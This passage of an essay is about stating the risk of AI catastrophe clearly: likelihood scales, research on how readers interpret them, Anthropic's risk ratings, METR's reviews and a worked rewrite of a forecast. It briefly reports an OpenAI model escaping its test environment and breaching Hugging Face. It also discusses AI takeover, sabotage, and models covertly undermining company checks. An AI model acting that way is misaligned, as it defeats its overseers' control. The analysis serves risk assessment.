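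These differences came from two starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so a sudden end to humanity is unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments could predict much.

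### Empty numbers or different worldviews

One reading is that the numbers contain almost no information about the risk. If capable people can study the same arguments for weeks and still differ by a factor of 170, the evidence barely constrains the answer, and a government largely determines the result when it chooses a panel. Another reason for doubt is that, for both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. That could be a sensible way to learn from people they trust, but it could also mean that the forecasts partly reflect which group a person belongs to.

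A reader who commented on the institute's summary argued against the concerned group. Long arguments about the future usually fail, the reader wrote, and one that can't persuade people with good forecasting records to put the risk at even 1% or 2% is probably not good enough to be an exception. The reader added that people who work on AI safety have more at stake, because they would be some of the most important people in history if they were right. Another commenter thought the concerned group had to rely on theory, because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs an argument for it, while a sceptic can point to the record.

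On the other reading, the numbers express real beliefs that follow from different worldviews. If the numbers were meaningless, the two groups probably would not agree closely about when powerful AI will arrive and about the next thousand years, yet differ by 405 years on when AI will take over from humans. Without figures, both groups might have said that AI poses a serious long-term risk, and nobody would have noticed that they differed mainly about this century. Stubbornness is also common in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that only about 34% of participants in adversarial collaborations said their beliefs had changed, while 24% said they had not and 41% said it was complicated.

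The worldview reading seems to explain better what the forecasters mean, but it doesn't make either figure reliable. A forecast can follow sensibly from a wrong starting point, and we can't tell for certain how AI will behave from either the history of extinct mammals or the usual pace of change.

The two readings imply different responses to new evidence. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their estimates, and in 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. This differs from a model copying itself or avoiding shutdown, but it is close enough to justify asking all 22 people for new figures. If the sceptics' estimates have risen by roughly as much as their earlier answers implied, the figures were responding to evidence. They would be much harder to defend if nobody has changed their estimate,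 or if everyone has changed it in line with their friends.

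## How to state the uncertainty

A forecaster whose figures respond to evidence still has to state them so that other people read them correctly. Governments and scientific bodies have worked on this for decades, but their likelihood scales differ so much that a 10% risk is "very unlikely" on one and at the second-highest level on another.

### Official scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, rates likelihood and confidence separately. Its likelihood scale gives each phrase a range of probabilities, so "unlikely" means 0% to 33% and "very unlikely" means 0% to 10%. Its confidence scale runs from very low to very high and reflects how good the evidence is and how much experts agree about it.

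US intelligence agencies follow a 2015 directive that divides the range from 1% to 99% into seven bands. "Unlikely" is 20% to 45%, and "very unlikely" is 5% to 20%. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. British analysts use a similar scale with gaps between the bands, so they have no phrase for a probability such as 7%.

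The January 2025 edition of the UK's National Risk Register places each risk on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. Likelihood is the chance that a "reasonable worst-case scenario" happens within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for deliberate attacks.

| Chance | IPCC | US intelligence | UK intelligence | UK risk register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
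| 0.3% | exceptionally unlikely | below the scale | remote chance | level 2 of 5 |
| 3% | extremely unlikely | almost no chance | remote chance | level 3 |
| 10% | very unlikely | very unlikely | highly unlikely | level 4 |
| 30% | unlikely | unlikely | unlikely | level 5 |

For AI catastrophe, the register's likelihood scale seems the most useful of these because it has four levels below 25%, where most published figures for 2030 fall. The American scale has one phrase for 1% to 5% and none for anything lower.

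The register's impact scale works less well. Its top level starts at about 1,000 deaths, so a disaster that kills 2,000 people and one that kills 800 million sit in the same row. The two time windows also make the grid easy to misread. A 10% chance of an attack within two years is about 23% over five years if the risk stays constant, so an AI-assisted attack would be more than twice as likely as an AI accident in the same place on the grid. (The government treats AI in general as a "chronic risk", which it analyses separately and leaves off the grid.)

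The IPCC reports some outcomes even when its scientists can't assign them a probability. In 2021 it gave a likely range for sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions, with a top end of about one metre. It added that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out, but gave this low confidence because scientists don't understand ice sheets well enough. That statement includes an event, a date, a condition and a reason for the doubt, and most statements about AI catastrophe leave out at least one of these. But "cannot be ruled out" could mean 0.1% or 10%, a difference that would matter to someone planning a sea wall.

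### How people read the words

In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the office that produced it, had meant a probability of about 65%, and was surprised to learn that a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean a much lower one. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

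A table of definitions doesn't help much if readers have to look for it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements that used the American phrases. Without definitions, an average of 32% of their interpretations matched the official bands. Printing the band in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised this to 66%. Putting the definitions behind a link, or in a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the phrase, made little difference.

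In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested 25 samples of the public, across 24 countries and many languages. People read the IPCC's phrases for probability as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and printing the numbers beside the words reduced the error. So someone who calls an AI catastrophe "very unlikely" will probably alarm readers more than intended if they mean 1%, and may do so even if they mean 10%.

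Stating a probability in words also loses information that a good forecaster has. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project to the bands that intelligence analysts use. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. These forecasts were about ordinary political questions, and nobody knows whether the difference between 8% and 10% means anything in a forecast of AI catastrophe.

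Admitting uncertainty reduced public trust only slightly in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, although many officials worry about losing that trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports the experiments, found that the loss came mostly from verbal hedges, such as saying that a figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Giving a numerical range did little harm. But these were estimates of facts, such as unemployment, with fairly narrow ranges. We can't tell from them whether readers would take a range of 1% to 24% for a catastrophe as an admission that the forecaster has no idea.

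### "Low" risk from Anthropic

AI bodies mostly use probability words without giving them numerical ranges. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, says that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Calling all three plausible discourages readers from ignoring any of them, but someone who gives acceleration a 5% chance and someone who gives it 60% could both agree with that statement.

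The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, described experts' disagreement about loss of control. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but considered it worth attention because it would be so severe. This description represents each view fairly and avoids an average that nobody believes. It would have been more informative if it had included the number of experts who held each view.

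Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Precise wording matters more here because officials will often have to act on the wording before they see better evidence.

AI companies' claims about their own systems have changed over the past year. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. In February 2026 Anthropic called the risk from its Claude Opus 4.6 model "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, changed the rating to "low".

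In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's explanation that its arguments support a rating of "very low" but that it chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. Ord and colleagues' arithmetic supports this kind of allowance for error, but readers can't tell from the single word "low" whether the danger went up or Anthropic's confidence went down. "Very low, with medium confidence" would have been clearer.

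The individual claims are just as imprecise. Anthropic argues that severe, unnoticed misalignment that would show up across many kinds of task is "very unlikely". If it exists anyway, Anthropic thinks it "somewhat likely" that someone would prevent it from causing catastrophic harm. A reader could interpret these phrases with an official scale, treating "somewhat likely" as "likely".

| Scale | Misalignment exists | Nobody prevents the harm | Both |
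|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence | 5–20% | 20–45% | 1–9% |
| IPCC | 0–10% | 0–34% | 0–3.4% |

The last column still has to be multiplied by the harm that such a model would do if nobody stopped it, so it isn't the chance of a catastrophe. Anthropic presumably has much smaller numbers in mind than 9%, but a reader can't know that from the words.

Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence, two of which it says make the misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Four weak arguments can add up to a strong one. Suppose that, starting from even odds, an "unlikely" line would take the chance down to 30% by itself and a "somewhat unlikely" line would take it to 40%. If the four are independent, the odds after all of them are

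$$\frac{3}{7} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{7} = \frac{4}{49}$$

or a chance of about 7.5%. If they all depend on one assumption and that assumption is false, they could be worth nothing. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if its models had strong covert abilities, meaning that they could undermine the company's checks without being caught. It thinks this unlikely. So the assumption that supports the rest has a weaker word attached to it than the conclusion does.

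### What METR's agreement is worth

METR reviewed the misalignment claim in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

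These statements are compatible, and together they show how to give a likelihood and a confidence separately. The second affects how much the first should reassure anyone. Suppose you initially think there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and a company would report "low" 95% of the time if the risk were low. How much its report of "low" should change your estimate then depends on how often it would report the same thing if the risk were high.

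| Chance of reporting "low" when the risk is high | Chance that the risk is high, after a report of "low" |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% |
| 60% | 14% |
| 95% | 20% |

In the last row the report is worthless, even though it may well be correct.

A "low" rating that depends on limited capability also applies only for a short time. Anthropic's assessment covers the models it had on 15 July 2026, three months before METR's review appeared, and doesn't try to forecast later ones. It is therefore compatible with Hubinger's figure of over 10% for the next decade, though the two could easily seem contradictory because they come from within the same company.

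Jurkovic and colleagues wrote a fairly lightweight review, based only on Anthropic's internal report, which Anthropic could have vetoed. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had much more non-public data for its review of another section of the same report, on the danger from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the company's February report did not adequately support a rating of "very low" for this danger.

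Better adjectives would solve only part of the problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that companies and outside investigators should publish far more of the underlying evidence. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and thinks that a careful reader of the report can interpret the incident about as well as she can. Publishing enough evidence to make that possible seems the right standard, although companies will keep some of it secret for commercial reasons, and few officials have time to read it all. Officials will still need a summary that expresses the uncertainty in words or numbers.

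### Good outcomes as well as bad ones

The official scales above are all used mostly for harms. AI could also do enormous good, and a forecast that covers only catastrophe leaves out these possible benefits, which a government also has to weigh.

People who expect great benefits from AI often see a serious chance of disaster too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2025) is the survey behind the 2047 and 2116 dates that Sarma and colleagues cite. It also asked 2,778 researchers to spread their probability over outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Sorting these people into optimists and doomers would lose most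 of the information in their answers. The question had no deadline, so the answers can't provide a figure for 2031.

LEAP's scale for AI's effect by 2040 measures only the size of the effect, so both a golden age and an extinction could count as Level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts on average gave a 35% chance to Level 8 and another 35% to Levels 9 and 10 combined. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average expected level rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters, which doesn't necessarily mean that either group became more worried.

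LEAP's catastrophe question gives a rough idea of how the 35% for Levels 9 and 10 divides. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at only 2%, so most of the 35% seems to be for enormous changes other than mass death, though some of those could still be very bad, such as a permanent dictatorship. The 35% is a sum of averages and the 2% is a median, so the share for mass death could be larger.

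In the same survey, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive overall effect on the US over the next 20 years. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. Most experts expected AI to make people better at solving problems, but 68.4% expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

When people don't know whether AI will turn out very well or very badly, they tend to say "it's 50-50", "we don't know" or "anything could happen". These sound alike but make different claims. Take three outcomes:

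| Statement | Very good | In between | Very bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| "50-50" | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Flat spread | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| "We don't know" | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–100% |

A "50-50" forecast between a very good and a very bad outcome is bold because it excludes every ordinary future. Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost only if the chance of a very bad outcome is above 40%. Someone who means "50-50" should buy it, while someone who spreads probability evenly across the range of outcomes should not. Someone who doesn't know the odds needs a further rule to decide.

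Giving every outcome the same probability isn't neutral either, because the result depends on how you divide up the outcomes. With three outcomes, "very bad" gets 33%. If you split it into extinction and permanent dictatorship, the chance of something very bad rises to 50%, even though you have learned nothing new about AI.

People also use "50%" to mean "I have no idea", as Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin showed in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999). Christiano has thought about AI takeover for years, and his estimate of a roughly even chance at full speed is unusually high. Someone who has never considered the question might also say "50-50", and a survey would record the same number for both.

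### Rewriting "10% chance of doom by 2030"

Imagine a forecaster who has just said this on a podcast. An editor could ask her what she means, one part at a time.

She defines "doom" as AI directly causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, which is LEAP's threshold. She should also give an exact date, and chooses 31 December 2030, because "by 2030" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. That difference matters a lot if the risk is climbing quickly.

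She is assuming that companies keep developing AI at about today's pace. If governments force a slowdown, which she gives a 20% chance, she thinks the risk is 2%. Her overall figure is then

$$0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 2\% = 8.4\%$$

so the 10% was a conditional forecast, and listeners had no way of knowing that.

Her 10% comes from a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives in time and a 25% chance that it then causes a catastrophe. She says she could defend anything from 20% to 60% for arrival and from 5% to 40% for catastrophe. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives a range of 1% to 24%. She defines a large benefit as world income per person at least 15% above its earlier trend, with most countries gaining and no catastrophe. She gives this a 50% chance if transformative AI arrives, with a range of 25% to 60%.

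| | Catastrophe | Large benefit, no catastrophe | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives (40%) | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| It does not (60%) | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Total | 10% | 20% | 70% |

(She treats the chance of catastrophe or a large benefit from weaker AI as too small to matter.)

A forecaster who gives a probability still has to say how good her evidence is. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving a probability together with a judgement of whether the knowledge behind it is strong, moderate or weak. This judgement is separate from the quality of the work, so a careful assessment of a question with hardly any data should still be rated "weak". Researchers who evaluate AI fairness seldom do this. In the studies of bias in AI hiring tools that the paper reviewed, 75% of the results had no measure of how much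 they might vary.

Her two figures deserve different labels because the evidence for them differs in strength. Her arrival figure relies on measured trends, such as the length of tasks AI can complete, and she calls that evidence moderate. The 25% depends on arguments about AI systems' goals and a few incidents, such as the Hugging Face breach, and she calls that evidence weak.

Finally, the editor asks what would change her mind. She picks AI completing month-long research projects without help by the end of 2027, and gives that an even chance. If it happens, she would raise the chance of arrival to 60%, and the total to 15%. If it doesn't, she has to lower them to 20% and 5%, because otherwise the two possible forecasts wouldn't average to the one she has now. Here is the result:

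> If companies keep developing AI at about today's pace, I put the chance that AI directly kills more than a tenth of humanity by 31 December 2030 at about 10%, and I could defend anything from 1% to 24%. I put the chance of a large rise in world income without such a catastrophe at 20% (5% to 36%). Most likely, neither happens. I have moderate evidence about when transformative AI will arrive and weak evidence about how dangerous it would be. If AI can do month-long research projects alone by the end of 2027, I will raise the 10% to 15%. Otherwise I will lower it to 5%.

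This is over 100 words long, and a headline has room for about ten. She can limit the loss of context by keeping the event, the date and the condition in the same sentence as the number, as the first sentence does. For readers who find percentages abstract, Wilson and colleagues suggest comparisons with coins or dice. Her range runs from roughly the chance of getting seven heads in a row to the chance of getting two.

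### What each side would still dislike

People who favour giving a probability would accept most of this but might ask what the range is for, since a scoring rule can grade 10% but not "anything from 1% to 24%". They could also ask whether she would still call 10% her estimate if someone offered her a bet at 20%. If she would decline because she thinks 20% is too high, then she believes 10%, and the plan for 2027 already shows how loosely she believes it.

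Narayanan and Kapoor would probably still call the 25% a hunch. The statement does describe the evidence as weak, but its precise dates and ranges could make it look more scientific than the original remark. They might accept a government using the forecast as a reason to fund research, but they would still object to using it to ban open models. Publishing the evidence about incidents and tests, as Cotra wants, would answer their objections better than any rewording of the forecast.

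A safety engineer would object that the statement leaves out how the catastrophe would happen. Suppose 5 points of the 25% come from engineered pandemics and 20 from AI takeover. Then pandemics account for only 2 of the 10 points in the total, and perfect screening of synthetic DNA would lower her forecast to 8%. An official deciding how much to spend on screening needs that breakdown more than the total.

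Those who prefer ranges and scenarios would delete the 10%, because readers will remember it and forget the range. They would also notice that her table counts a takeover that kills few people, or a permanent dictatorship, as "neither", so "most likely, neither happens" is less comforting than it sounds. Sarma and colleagues add that a bare probability tells a decision-maker little about whether any particular action would change it. Her 2% risk under a slowdown therefore belongs in the statement, along with her estimate of the benefit in that case. If a slowdown cut the chance of the large benefit from 20% to 6%, a government could see that it was giving up 14 points of that chance to remove 8 points of risk.
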